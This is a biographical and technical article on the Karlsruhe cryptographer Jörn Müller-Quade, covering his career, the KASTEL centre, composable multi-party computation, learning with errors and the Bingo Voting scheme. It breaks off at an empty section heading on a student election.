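# Jörn Müller-Quade: Karlsruhe cryptographer and writer on AI security

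## Education, posts and the Karlsruhe institutions

Jörn Müller-Quade is a German cryptographer and professor of cryptography and security at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). He is also a director at the FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik, a Karlsruhe institute that transfers computer science research to companies, and the spokesperson of KASTEL, the city's centre for IT security research. Cryptography is the study of how to protect information from people who try to read, alter or forge it. Much of his work concerns protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages that let people who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as an election count, without revealing their inputs to each other.

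Since 2018 he has led a working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's national network of AI experts. People ask for his views on AI security partly because of that post and partly because of where he works. He is a theorist by training and is used to asking what one can prove about a system. He also heads a centre whose researchers have attacked the traffic light recognition of a real autonomous car.

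### From computer algebra to cryptography

Müller-Quade studied computer science in Erlangen and Karlsruhe and took his doctorate in 1998 at what was then Universität Karlsruhe (TH), according to his KIT profile. His field was computer algebra, which uses exact symbolic expressions instead of rounded numbers. A biography of the Karlsruhe computer science professor Thomas Beth, published by ZKM, the city's art and media centre, lists a paper the two wrote together in 1999, "Calculating Generators for Invariant Fields of Linear Algebraic Groups". The paper concerns expressions that stay the same under a group of transformations. For example, rotating the plane about the origin changes the coordinates x and y but not x² + y². Sums, products and quotients of unchanged expressions are also unchanged, so together they form a field. The task is to compute a finite list of these expressions from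 which all the others can be built.

From 1999 to 2001 he was a postdoc at the Imai Laboratory of the University of Tokyo. A 2005 paper he wrote with Hideki Imai and three others deals with quantum secret sharing, which divides a secret among several holders so that only certain groups of them can recover it. He then returned to Karlsruhe, where he led the local part of a joint project on quantum cryptography until 2003, funded by the federal research ministry (BMBF). The best-known method in that field sends a key as the states of single photons. An eavesdropper has to measure the photons to learn anything, and measuring disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect the eavesdropping.

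From 2003 to 2008 he headed a junior research group under the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme, which funds young scientists to run their own teams. The group studied cryptography that stays secure for decades. The Karlsruhe computer science faculty's *Jahresbericht der Fakultät für Informatik und der mit ihr verbundenen Informatikeinrichtungen* (2005) lists three members and two approaches: protocols that preserve secrecy even against unlimited computing power, and protocols that depend on an assumption only while they run, so that breaking it later gains an attacker nothing. In the same years he worked on two European projects. PROSECCO developed quantum protocols for secure joint computation with partners in Cambridge, Aarhus, Munich and Innsbruck, and produced more than 40 papers before it ended in 2005. SECOQC, which began in April 2004, examined whether quantum cryptography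 could become a commercial product.

Accounts differ on when he took over the Karlsruhe group. KIT dates his chair to 2009. World of Industries' *Wibu-Systems Appoints Müller-Quade* (2026), a trade-press reprint of a company announcement, says he has headed the cryptography division "at Kastel" since 2008. That cannot be literally right, because KASTEL began in 2011. The better date for the professorship is 2009, though he may have run the group in some form from 2008, when his Emmy Noether funding ended.

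### Beth's institute and the FZI

Thomas Beth had studied mathematics, physics and medicine, and came to Karlsruhe as a professor in 1985. From 1988 he directed the European Institute for System Security (EISS), and in his later years he built up the Institute for Algorithms and Cognitive Systems, which covered computer algebra, coding theory, cryptography and quantum computing. Müller-Quade moved from algebra to quantum protocols and then to cryptography without changing departments.

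By 2005 the EISS was a research unit inside Beth's larger institute. It coordinated PROSECCO and also looked for weaknesses in encryption schemes. Its researchers worked with the Weizmann Institute in Israel to design special hardware for factoring large numbers faster. Factoring the number in a public key breaks RSA, one of the most common encryption schemes, and the Karlsruhe faculty thought that such hardware might make it possible to break RSA keys then in use. Other EISS members found that no known algorithm could generate secure keys for a newly proposed encryption scheme.

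Beth died of cancer on 17 August 2005, aged 55, according to *In Memoriam* by his former colleagues Grassl, Klappenecker and Roetteler. The faculty advertised his chair under the title "IT-Sicherheit". By 2011 Müller-Quade headed an Institute of Cryptography and Security, where Dennis Hofheinz, who had been on Beth's staff until August 2005, was junior professor. KIT traces the present research group to that institute and to the Institute of Theoretical Informatics, "through multiple restructurings". The EISS still exists as an affiliate of the group and now works with the FZI and industrial partners to put cryptography into practice. Willi Geiselmann, who was senior academic staff under Beth in 2005, is on Müller-Quade's staff list in the KIT profile.

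The FZI dates from 1985. Its directors, who have included Müller-Quade since 2010, are professors who keep their university chairs. Its employees do applied research and development with and for companies, which gives cryptographers a way to take their work beyond journal articles. A firm brings a problem, the institute builds a prototype, and the firm decides whether to turn it into a product. In 2024 the FZI developed its competence centre for IT security into a research division, "Cybersecurity and Law", for which Müller-Quade is a spokesperson.

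### KASTEL

In November 2010 Germany's research ministry (BMBF) announced a competition for centres of IT security research. The winners, chosen in February 2011, were Darmstadt, Saarbrücken and Karlsruhe, whose centre was named KASTEL. KIT (2011) put total funding for the three centres at about €17 million over four years, and a BMBF flyer gives KASTEL's funding as €4 million. KASTEL's institutional partners were KIT, the FZI and Fraunhofer IOSB, an applied research institute for optronics and image processing. KIT called Müller-Quade "one of the initiators". The centre opened officially on 17 October 2011, and the evening's programme lists a keynote by the head of crypto technology at the Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (KASTEL, 2011).

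The acronym stands for Kompetenzzentrum für angewandte Sicherheitstechnologie (competence centre for applied security technology). It also alludes to Castel del Monte, Emperor Frederick II's thirteenth-century castle in Apulia. Visitors who had passed the castle's outer walls could still reach the emperor only through a guarded courtyard, and the centre's founders wanted the same protection against people already inside.

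Müller-Quade (2011) made the scientific case for the centre in *KASTEL*. He complained that the branches of computer science that deal with security had each become highly developed but did not fit together. Cryptographers typically ignored programming errors, while specialists in program analysis had good tools for finding errors that let a secret value leak into a public variable. Nobody knew whether combining a cryptographic guarantee with one from program analysis ruled out every leak in the finished code. The fields also used the word "security" differently. Cryptographers meant a provable mathematical property, security engineers meant resistance to known attacks, and software engineers meant compliance with contracts between components, while lawyers asked about data protection and liability.

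KASTEL's remedy was to have eleven research groups, in fields from theoretical cryptography to law, jointly build prototypes and record where their methods did not fit together. They chose three. The first was a smart home that adjusts its power use to the supply without exposing the residents' habits. The second was a platform where competing companies could work on shared documents in the cloud. The third was a video surveillance system for public places that reduces the raw footage to an abstract representation, which it protects with cryptography.

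The ministry planned to fund the centres for two four-year phases, the second dependent on an evaluation, and expected each centre to find its own income afterwards. KASTEL passed its evaluation in 2014, and the ministry extended and considerably increased its funding. Permanent funding came through the Helmholtz Association, which runs Germany's big national research centres on long-term public money. Its reviewers assessed KASTEL in 2017 and 2018 and recommended making its funding permanent, according to KASTEL's *Insight Special Issue 2025* (2025). At the start of 2021 the centre's main research fields became a Helmholtz "topic" named Engineering Secure Systems, and KIT set up an Institute of Information Security and Dependability to continue the work "for an unlimited period of time", as KIT's informatics faculty put it. (KIT's profile of Müller-Quade dates the change to 2020, but the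 funding period began in 2021.) The three founding partners kept the name for their wider alliance, KASTEL Security Research Labs.

The centre is permanent, but its current funding period runs to 2027, and the Helmholtz Association scheduled a scientific evaluation for 2025 and a strategic one for 2026 ahead of the next period. The centre also narrowed its task. It concentrates on critical infrastructure and on problems without a known solution, and leaves aside security failures caused by neglecting established practice.

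Three research groups now work on general methods: one on measuring security, one on secure computation and communication, and one on human and social factors. Three laboratories apply the methods:

- The energy lab has models of renewable power plants, digital substations and power-plant controllers at KIT's Campus North. Its researchers demonstrate a multi-stage attack through a protocol common in industrial control systems. They also show how false GPS signals can take a transformer offline, because digital substations need precise time from satellites.
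- The mobility lab works on autonomous driving and vehicle communication. Its researchers attack the neural network that recognises traffic lights, either through a backdoor in the network or by manipulating it in operation, and can make a car run a red light. Earlier demonstrations had used recorded data; the Karlsruhe team was the first to do it with a complete autonomous vehicle in real conditions.
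- The production lab runs miniature factory processes with genuine control components.

One case from the production lab shows how such hardware helps the centre's theorists. Industrial networks often send data packets redundantly, so that losing one does no harm. The communication group devised a theoretical attack on this mechanism for a generic class of systems, but could not tell whether it would work in a real plant. They then used the lab's equipment to refine the attack until it worked.

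Measuring security is the most ambitious part of the programme. In one example, an assembly table uses cameras and AI to guide workers through their tasks. The recordings help with quality control, but an employer could also use them to spy on staff. The researchers began with a cryptographic security proof for the system, calculated what an attack would cost, and then used game theory to estimate how strongly an employer would be tempted to request footage without good reason. These figures depend on assumptions about costs and motives, which are much less certain than the proof.

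As spokesperson, Müller-Quade leads the executive board of the Helmholtz topic together with an office manager and a co-spokesperson, Christian Wressnegger, who works on the security of machine learning. He also heads the KIT institute. The job includes speaking publicly for the field. In October 2026 he signed a Karlsruhe declaration on digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own digital technology, and gave several interviews about a flaw in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. He rated the flaw extremely critical because attackers could take over affected servers completely. He advises the federal government as a member of the scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council (KIT, 2021).

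### Other posts and the art centre

Müller-Quade has been spokesperson of the topic network on security at acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, since 2017. Two of his group's designs won the German IT Security Prize, in 2008 and 2014. The Federal Constitutional Court heard him as an expert on voting machines in 2008.

In April 2026 Wibu-Systems, a Karlsruhe company that sells software protection and licensing technology, announced Müller-Quade's appointment to its supervisory board. The company had worked with him for years, including on the design that won in 2014. He praised it for using transparent security concepts instead of "security through obscurity", meaning protection that fails once the attacker knows how it works. This is a respectable technical standard, but he was assessing a company on whose board he sits.

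He has shown works at the ZKM, the Karlsruhe art and media centre, in the exhibitions "Future Cinema", "Lichtkunst aus Kunstlicht", "Global Control and Censorship" and "Open Codes". The installation "Code Beautiful Like a Clock", which he made with his colleague Jeremias Mechler, was on view there in July 2025. Visitors turn a dial to slow down or speed up a running program. One side of the installation shows the steps inside the processor, the middle shows the matching lines of code, and the other side shows the pattern the program draws.

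### Encryption, signatures, commitments and proof

His research builds on standard tools such as encryption, which turns a message into a ciphertext that only the holder of the right key can decrypt. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. Cryptographers define secrecy through a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above one-half.

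A digital signature protects the origin and integrity of a message. The signer computes it from the message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The scheme is secure if an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. Müller-Quade's Emmy Noether group pointed out, however, that signatures in an election could leave voters unable to deny how they had voted, which would make it possible to sell votes.

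A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The sender first fixes a value and hands over data that depend on it, and later opens the commitment for the receiver to check. The commitment must be hiding, which means that the receiver learns nothing about the value before the opening, and binding, which means that the sender cannot open it to a different value. Two people can use a commitment to toss a fair coin by telephone. Alice commits to 0 or 1, Bob says 0 or 1, and Alice opens her commitment. Equal bits count as heads and different bits as tails. Hiding prevents Bob from adapting his choice to hers, and binding prevents Alice from changing hers afterwards.

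Müller-Quade's group uses provable security to establish that such a scheme is secure. In KIT's profile, the group objects that testing a scheme against all known attacks protects it only until someone finds a new one. Provable security requires a precise security goal, a model of reality that fixes what the attacker can see and do, and explicit assumptions, for example that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any attacker who violates the goal within the model into a method for solving the problem assumed to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no attacker can violate the goal within the model, even with an idea that nobody has had yet.

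People do break schemes that come with a proof. According to KIT's profile, this shows that the model or the assumptions were not realistic enough, and one can now improve the model or drop the assumption. That is right if the proof is correct, but published proofs sometimes contain mistakes.

Müller-Quade's 2011 article gives a good example of a security model that was too narrow. Bank cards of the time carried a chip with provably secure cryptography, and most also had a magnetic stripe in case the chip failed. A thief who had copied the stripe and learned the PIN could disable the chip on his own card, and the terminal would fall back to the stripe. The proof of the chip's security still held, but it did not cover the stripe. Cars had a similar problem with a forgotten assumption. The designers of the CAN bus, the internal network that links a vehicle's components, gave it no security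 mechanisms because an attacker would first have to break into the car. Engineers later connected the bus to wireless communication.

He had encountered the problem in his own field some years before. In April 2004 researchers carried out the first bank transfer protected by quantum cryptography, which drew wide attention. Security proofs for quantum key exchange assume that the two parties can authenticate the ordinary messages they exchange alongside the photons, so that each knows the other sent them. Beth, Müller-Quade and their colleague Rainer Steinwandt examined the protocol behind the transfer and found it insecure. The weakness was in the authentication, not the quantum part, and it let an attacker alter the key that one of the two parties ended up with.

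## Research on protocols that stay secure when combined

Much of Müller-Quade's work is on secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which parties compute a result together while keeping their inputs secret. For example, bidders can determine the winner of an auction without revealing the losing bids, and two countries can find the names on both of their wanted lists without exchanging the lists. MPC protocols exist for almost every task that a computer can carry out efficiently, as Mechler points out in *Frameworks and Protocols for Composable Multi-Party Computation* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Müller-Quade supervised. According to KIT, Müller-Quade's group has also worked on detecting payment fraud in sensitive data and on training neural networks jointly.

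### A sum of secret numbers

Suppose Alice holds the number 30, Bob 45 and Carol 20, and they want to know only the total. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. Each splits their number into three random shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends the other two over private channels.

| | Share held by Alice | Share held by Bob | Share held by Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
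| Alice's 30 | 12 | 71 | 47 |
| Bob's 45 | 88 | 5 | 52 |
| Carol's 20 | 63 | 90 | 67 |
| Subtotal | 63 | 66 | 66 |

They each add up the column they hold and announce the subtotal. The three subtotals make 195, which is 95 modulo 100.

Alice has seen her own row, the 88 and 63 in her column, and the subtotals. She can work out that the two shares Bob holds from himself and Carol add to 95, because 71 + 95 gives 66, but she cannot tell how the 95 divides between them. If Bob's row had been 88, 40, 82 and Carol's 63, 55, 37, which stand for 10 and 55, Alice would have seen the same figures. Every pair of numbers that adds to 65 fits what she saw equally well. She does learn the 65, but she could have got that by subtracting her own 30 from the total. Bob and Carol are in the same position.

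This protocol works only if everyone follows it. If Carol announces her subtotal last, she can choose it to produce any total she likes. The parties can prevent this by committing to their subtotals before anyone reveals one. Carol can still make the total wrong by committing to a wrong number, so complete protocols add further checks.

### Why security alone is not enough

Commitments create a problem when several people use them at once. Suppose bidders in an auction commit to their bids and open them after the deadline. With some commitment schemes, anyone can turn a commitment to x into a commitment to x + 1 without knowing x. Alice commits to €500. Bob takes her commitment, adds one and submits the result as his own bid. When Alice opens hers, Bob uses her opening data to open his, and he wins with €501.

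Alice's commitment was hiding, since Bob did not know her bid before she opened it. Both commitments were binding, since neither bidder could switch to another value. Hiding and binding are defined for one commitment between two people, so the definitions do not cover what Bob did with a second one.

Universal composability (UC), a definition of security that the cryptographer Ran Canetti proposed in 2001, does cover it. It compares two situations. In the first, the parties run the real protocol π in the presence of an attacker A. In the second, they give their inputs to an imaginary, perfectly honest helper, the ideal functionality F, which computes the result and returns it. For the sum, F takes in 30, 45 and 20 and gives everyone 95. An attacker can do almost nothing against F, so the protocol is secure if attacking π achieves no more than attacking F.

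To prove this, cryptographers construct a simulator S, an attacker on the ideal situation that reproduces whatever A can do in the real one. In the example, suppose A only observes what Alice sees. The simulator is given her number, 30, and the total, 95. It picks the two shares she receives and Bob's subtotal at random, then chooses Carol's subtotal to make the total 95. These simulated figures have the same probabilities as the real ones, so everything Alice sees could be produced from 30 and 95 alone.

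The environment Z stands for everything else that is going on, including other protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and can talk to the attacker throughout. At the end it outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which situation it is in. The protocol π is UC-secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that for every efficient Z

|Pr[Exec(π, A, Z) = 1] − Pr[Exec(F, S, Z) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

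Exec is the environment's output, n is the security parameter (such as the key length), and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. This means that no environment can tell the two situations apart with a noticeable advantage.

Bob's trick makes the protocol fail this test. The environment sets Alice's bid to 500, and Bob's bid opens as 501. In the ideal situation, the simulator has to give F a bid for Bob before Alice opens hers, when it has no access to the 500. It therefore cannot match the real outcome, and the environment detects the difference.

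This demanding definition makes the composition theorem possible. If a larger protocol is secure when it calls on F, and π is a UC-secure realisation of F, then the larger protocol remains secure when π replaces F. *Universal Composability is Robust Compilation* (2019) explains that designers can therefore analyse the larger protocol using the ideal version, F, without considering the details of π.

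Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that UC-secure commitments between two parties are impossible if the parties have nothing beyond an authenticated connection. When the sender cheats, the simulator has to read the value out of the commitment to pass it to F. If it could do so from the messages alone, a dishonest receiver could run the same program and read the value too, so the commitment would not be hiding.

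The usual solution is a trusted setup, such as a random string published by a trusted party. In the ideal situation, the simulator chooses this string and can build in a secret trapdoor that a real receiver does not have. Mechler objects that people use MPC because they distrust each other, and that it is often unclear whom they would trust to supply the string. If the supplier cheats, all security may be lost.

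### Commitments with a time limit

Broadnax, Mechler and Müller-Quade replaced the trusted party with a time limit in *Environmentally Friendly Composable Multi-Party Computation in the Plain Model* (2021). Other researchers had already avoided a setup by giving the simulator enormous computing power, but this weakens the guarantee for protocols running alongside. An attack on π that achieves no more than a simulator able to break ordinary encryption might still break the encryption of an unrelated protocol. The new method is "environmentally friendly" because it does not endanger other protocols in this way.

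A timed commitment hides its value only for a limited number of computing steps, and anyone who carries out those steps can force it open. Such a scheme can use a long chain of squarings modulo the product of two large primes, which only someone who knows the primes can shortcut. The paper's example is a coin toss with a commitment that is secure for 10¹⁵ steps. An attacker who manages 10¹⁰ steps a second would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to force it open, which leaves a wide margin if the protocol requires an answer within one second.

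In the new definition, the parties can set timers that count the steps of everyone in the real execution, but not the simulator's. The simulator can therefore force a timed commitment open "in time", while a real attacker cannot. The paper's central construction uses this as follows, with 40 pairs of shares as an example:

1. The sender splits the value into two random shares, does this 40 times with fresh randomness, and makes ordinary commitments to all 80 shares.
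2. The receiver picks one share from each pair at random and puts the list of picks in a timed commitment.
3. To open the value, the sender announces all 80 shares. The receiver checks that the timer has not run out and that every pair gives the same value, and then opens the list.
4. The sender opens the 40 commitments on the list. The receiver compares them with the announced shares, and the other 40 stay sealed.

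A sender who wants to switch to a different value has to change one share in every pair and guess each time which one the receiver did not pick. The chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a trillion. The simulator forces the list open to find which shares will stay sealed, then changes only those. A real attacker could open the list only after it had become useless. The researchers use this commitment to build a coin toss, which generates the random string that a trusted party would otherwise have to supply.

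The result is general MPC without a trusted setup, in a number of rounds that does not grow with the security parameter. Existing UC protocols can also use the new commitment. But the new definition lacks the full composition theorem. It allows a designer to replace one call to an ideal functionality, but security with several copies needs a separate proof, which Broadnax and colleagues supplied for their commitment. They assume that the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. Like ordinary UC security, their approach does not protect neighbouring protocols that themselves rely on time limits. A slow connection could cause honest parties to miss a deadline and abort.

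### Switches and data diodes

Hardware offers another way round the impossibility result. One party can program a sealed device, called a token, and hand it to the other. In 2013 Müller-Quade and three colleagues showed that a constant number of these tokens is enough for UC security, even if the recipient does not trust them and can reset them. The tokens must withstand physical tampering.

In *Fortified Multi-Party Computation* (2021), Broadnax, Koch and colleagues require less of the hardware and use it to counter a different threat. Ordinary MPC protects honest parties from dishonest ones, but it does not protect a party whose computer is hacked during the protocol. Suppose Alice has just split her input into shares and is about to send them. If malware takes over her machine at that moment, it can read all the shares and add them up to recover her input.

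Nobody can hack a computer remotely while it cannot receive messages, and their remedy relies on this. They use air-gap switches, which physically disconnect a line, and data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. A party receives its input and goes offline. It splits the input into shares, signs them and sends them through a data diode to a small encryption unit, which fetches the other parties' public keys and sends out the encrypted shares. The party goes back online for the joint computation only after erasing everything it no longer needs, including the signing key and all shares but its own. The result arrives encrypted, and a separate output module checks, decrypts and displays it.

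The protocol assumes that the encryption unit, the output module, the diodes and the switches are simple enough to resist remote attacks. Only their owners have to trust them, and they need not be tamper-proof. Someone who hacks a party after it has received its input cannot read or change that party's input or output unless the attacker controls all the parties, but can still block the output. The protocol gives no such protection against someone with physical access to the devices, or against malware that arrives before or with the input. It still needs a trusted setup for the joint computation, so it adds to UC security without removing the obstacle that Canetti and Fischlin found.

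If the modules can be hacked after all, the versions that tolerate the corruption of all but one party fall back to roughly the security of ordinary MPC. Broadnax and colleagues take this as a sign that security is not binary.

### Secrecy that outlasts its assumptions

An attacker can also record a protocol today and wait for better computers. Müller-Quade's co-author Dominique Unruh later wrote in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* that cryptographers can judge fairly well which problems are hard now, but can make little more than an educated guess about the more distant future.

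In *Long-term Security and Universal Composability* (2007), Müller-Quade and Unruh combined long-term security with UC. They call a protocol long-term secure if an attacker with limited computing power during the run learns nothing more even after gaining unlimited power later. The paper continued the work of Müller-Quade's Emmy Noether group on assumptions that need to hold only while a protocol runs.

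They found that a trusted random string, the usual setup for UC, is not enough for long-term secure commitments. A commitment that hides its value forever contains no information about that value, so the simulator has nothing to extract. The simulator could plant a rigged string that makes commitments contain the value. An ordinary attacker would not notice, but one with unlimited computing power could later recognise the string as rigged and so distinguish the simulation from the real protocol.

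*Universally Composable Quantum Multi-Party Computation* (2009) reports that Müller-Quade and Unruh found a setup that works. It uses signature cards, which sign messages with a key that even their owner cannot read out. To commit, the sender first has the card sign the secret data. The simulator plays the part of the card, which gives it access to the data.

Sixteen years after the first paper, Müller-Quade's group found a way to make the random string suffice. Mechler's thesis describes a simulator that "rewinds" the other party, resetting it to an earlier point, asking a different question and learning the secret by comparing the two answers. Rewinding normally causes trouble in UC because the simulator cannot rewind the rest of the world, and the thesis contains new techniques to deal with this. Oblivious transfer is a basic building block of MPC in which a receiver obtains one of two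 messages without the sender learning which. The thesis also proves that, in its setting, oblivious transfer can have long-term security for one of the two parties but never for both.

*The Quantum Decoherence Model* (2025), the most recent step, which Müller-Quade wrote with Döttling, Koch and four others, relies on the decay of quantum states. It assumes an attacker who has limited computing power during the protocol and for some time afterwards. Much later the attacker gains unlimited computing power, but by then can remember only a limited number of qubits, or quantum bits, from the earlier period. The attacker can store copies of ordinary messages indefinitely, but has to measure most quantum messages early, before having the power to work out which measurement would be useful.

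The main construction in *The Quantum Decoherence Model* is a non-interactive commitment scheme. It is binding even if the sender has unlimited computing power, and it keeps the committed value secret from the receiver in the long term. It can be used to build general secure multi-party computation with long-term security. The work came out of *Everlasting Security for Quantum Cryptographic Protocols for Encrypted Computing*, a KASTEL project with the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. A cryptography conference accepted the paper for 2026.

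The proof uses a quantum random oracle, an idealised hash function that behaves like a perfectly random table. In practice, a real hash function has to take its place. The assumed limit on memory also depends on how technology develops. Engineers are working on error correction to make quantum states last longer, and the proof would not cover an attacker with a large, durable quantum memory.

### Learning with errors

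Even a long-term secure protocol may rely on a computational problem being hard to solve while the protocol runs. Quantum computers threaten older choices such as factoring. A leading replacement is learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors.

For a small example, take the secret numbers 4 and 7 and calculate modulo 23. The exact equations might be

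5·4 + 3·7 = 18 and 2·4 + 9·7 = 2.

Now add an error of +1 to the first result and −1 to the second. The attacker sees the coefficients and the results 19 and 1, and has to find x and y with

5x + 3y ≈ 19 and 2x + 9y ≈ 1.

Without errors, schoolbook algebra would give the secret. If the attacker treats the noisy equations as exact, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, x = 22 and y = 8. With a few more equations, the attacker could find the secret by trying all 529 possible pairs. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, far too many to try every possibility, and elimination fails because adding equations also adds up their errors.

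Confidence in the learning-with-errors (LWE) problem rests largely on a proof that anyone who can solve random LWE instances can also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, even in their hardest cases. That proof required errors drawn from a bell curve, which are awkward to generate. In "Lossy Codes and a New Variant of the Learning-With-Errors Problem" (2013), Döttling and Müller-Quade proved a similar result for errors that are equally likely to take any value in an interval. Their result requires the number of equations to be fixed in advance, which is acceptable for most applications.

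Their proof replaces the random coefficients with specially constructed ones, the "lossy codes" of the title. The errors then remove so much information that nobody can recover the secret, even with unlimited computing power. No efficient attacker can tell the special coefficients from random ones, so none can solve the problem with random coefficients either. Otherwise, an attacker could tell the two apart by checking whether their method of solving the problem worked.

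The result concerns plain LWE. Practical standards mostly use Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, more compact variants with additional structure that new quantum algorithms targeted in 2026.

### Proofs and their models

The standard objection to this research is that a proof covers only its model. The group replies that an attack shows which part of the model or which assumption to correct, and this fits its own papers well. UC had no notion of time, so the group added timers. Earlier models of MPC treated every hacked computer as completely compromised, so the group distinguished remote attacks from physical ones.

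That second correction nearly introduced a new gap. In UC, the participants take turns, and the attacker gets no turn while a party exchanges messages with its own modules. Under this rule, a party could stay online with secret data, pass them to a module, receive a confirmation and erase them before the attacker could act. This would have counted as secure under the definition, although real malware can act during those steps. The researchers noticed the problem and changed the rule in *Fortified Multi-Party Computation*.

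The reply explains well how the field learns, but it is less help to people who relied on the old model, because correcting a definition does not make leaked data secret again. Designs that limit the damage from a wrong assumption are a stronger answer. Mechler points to widely used schemes that failed, including the cipher DES and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, and constructs a commitment that its sender can renew. Before the old assumption fails, the sender commits to the same value again under a new one and proves that the value has not changed. This works because only the binding property depends on the assumption, and binding has to last only until the sender opens the commitment. Renewal could not protect hiding in the same way, since an attacker may already have a copy of the old commitment.

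## Two prize-winning designs: Bingo Voting and Blurry Box

Two designs from Müller-Quade's group have won first place in the German IT Security Prize, which the Horst Görtz Foundation has awarded every two years since 2006. First place was worth €100,000 both times. Bingo Voting, which lets voters check an election held on voting machines, won in 2008. Blurry Box, which protects software against copying, won in 2014, when the jury chose from 66 entries and looked mainly for innovation, market potential and usability.

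### How Bingo Voting counts

A voter should be able to check that the machine counted their vote, but should not be able to prove to a vote buyer how they voted. Bohli, Mueller-Quade and Roehrich (2007), in *Bingo Voting*, met both demands with a separate device that draws random numbers. They suggested a bingo cage. Henrich (2012), in *Improving and Analysing Bingo Voting*, a doctoral thesis that Müller-Quade supervised, sets out the steps:

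1. Before the election, the authority prepares one "dummy vote" per candidate for every eligible voter. A dummy vote is a pair of commitments, one to a random number and one to the candidate's name. The authority publishes all the pairs, still sealed, and proves that each candidate has the same number of them.
2. In the booth, the voter picks a candidate on the machine. Only then does the generator draw a fresh number and display it.
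3. The machine prints a receipt with a number beside each candidate. The chosen candidate gets the fresh number. Every other candidate gets a number from one of their own dummy votes, which the machine marks as used.
4. The voter checks that the number beside the chosen candidate matches the display, and takes the receipt home.
5. After the polls close, the authority publishes copies of all receipts and opens the unused dummy votes. It also proves that every number on a receipt except one came from a dummy vote for the right candidate.

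Each vote therefore uses up one dummy vote from every candidate except the chosen one, and the number of dummy votes a candidate has left is the number of votes that candidate received. Suppose five voters choose between A and B. A's dummy votes contain the numbers 1042, 2718, 3391, 5560 and 8127, and B's contain 0935, 4476, 6203, 7719 and 9284.

| Voter | Choice | Number beside A | Number beside B |
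|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3856 (fresh) | 4476 |
| 2 | B | 2718 | 6671 (fresh) |
| 3 | A | 1490 (fresh) | 9284 |
| 4 | A | 5028 (fresh) | 0935 |
| 5 | B | 8127 | 9913 (fresh) |

The two votes for B used two of A's dummies, leaving 1042, 3391 and 5560. The three votes for A used three of B's, leaving 6203 and 7719, so A wins by three votes to two. If voter 5 had stayed home, A would have four unused dummies and B two. The authority would then subtract one from each for the absent voter, making the result three to one.

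The printed receipts do not show which number is fresh, and the proof in step 5 must not reveal it. The type of commitment makes this possible. To commit to a value m, the authority picks a random r and computes c = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying c by hˢ disguises it, giving gᵐhʳ⁺ˢ, which contains the same m but looks unrelated to c. For voter 1's receipt, the authority takes the sealed dummy vote with 4476 and adds a new pair of commitments for 3856 and A. It disguises and shuffles the two pairs twice, then opens the final versions so that everyone can compare them with the receipt. A coin toss decides which of the two shuffles it must reveal. If it cheated in one of them, it has a one-half chance of being caught, and repeating the proof raises that chance. The other shuffle stays secret, so nobody can trace a line on the receipt back to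 a dummy vote.

For any commitment c and any value m′, some r′ opens c to m′, so nobody can work out the committed value from c alone, even with unlimited computing power. Bingo Voting thus applies the group's idea of long-term security. Votes stay secret permanently despite the published data, and only the binding property rests on a computational assumption.

### Why the receipt is no use to a vote buyer

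Someone who has paid voter 1 to choose A sees 3856 beside A and 4476 beside B on the receipt. Both numbers look random and the display in the booth has gone blank, so the receipt would look just as plausible if the voter had chosen B. Henrich cites a proof by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt that voters can show only that they took part.

The number appears only after the voter has chosen, so a vote buyer can't tie instructions to it, such as "vote for A if it is even". In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, Gat (2026) acknowledges this advantage but argues that the order helps a dishonest machine. For example, a rigged generator could show voter 1 the number 2718, which is already in one of A's dummy votes. The receipt correctly has 2718 beside A, but the machine can now treat that line as the dummy, invent a number for B and present it as the fresh one. All the proofs still work, and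 the vote counts for B. Because the voter chooses first, the machine can be programmed to use this trick only when it is safe. Gat's own scheme draws the number before the vote and accepts weaker protection against coercion.

### What voters still have to trust

Voters therefore have to trust the generator more than any other part. Even a generator that works correctly may repeat a dummy number by chance if the numbers are too short. Henrich modified the scheme to make harmful repeats rarer and calculated that numbers of 30 bits, or six characters, would then keep the expected number of votes open to this manipulation below one. One ball from a standard 75-ball bingo cage provides only about 6 bits. Five balls from a cage of 100 would provide 33, but drawing them takes longer. Henrich left open how to design a reliable mechanical generator that voters can understand.

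Votes stay secret only if the voting machine, which has access to all of them, does not leak them, even through the electromagnetic radiation of its screen. Gat adds that anyone who obtains the data for opening the used dummy votes can prove how the holder of a receipt voted. In 2016 Müller-Quade and three colleagues proposed a second device that lets voters choose between fresh and dummy numbers themselves, without revealing their choice to the voting machine.

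Finally, the protection depends on some voters looking up their receipts, so it is a matter of probability, although KIT's *Innovation Award for Reliable Voting Method* (2008) promised confirmation of "100% correct counting". If a random 5 percent of voters check, an attacker who alters ten published receipts escapes detection about 60 percent of the time, and one who alters a hundred escapes 0.6 percent of the time. This protects a national election better than a club election decided by two votes. It also fails if the attacker collects receipts that people have thrown away, since nobody will check those. Henrich's remedy is to print on each receipt a short fingerprint computed from the previous one, so that checking one receipt also protects the earlier ones.

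### The Karlsruhe student election

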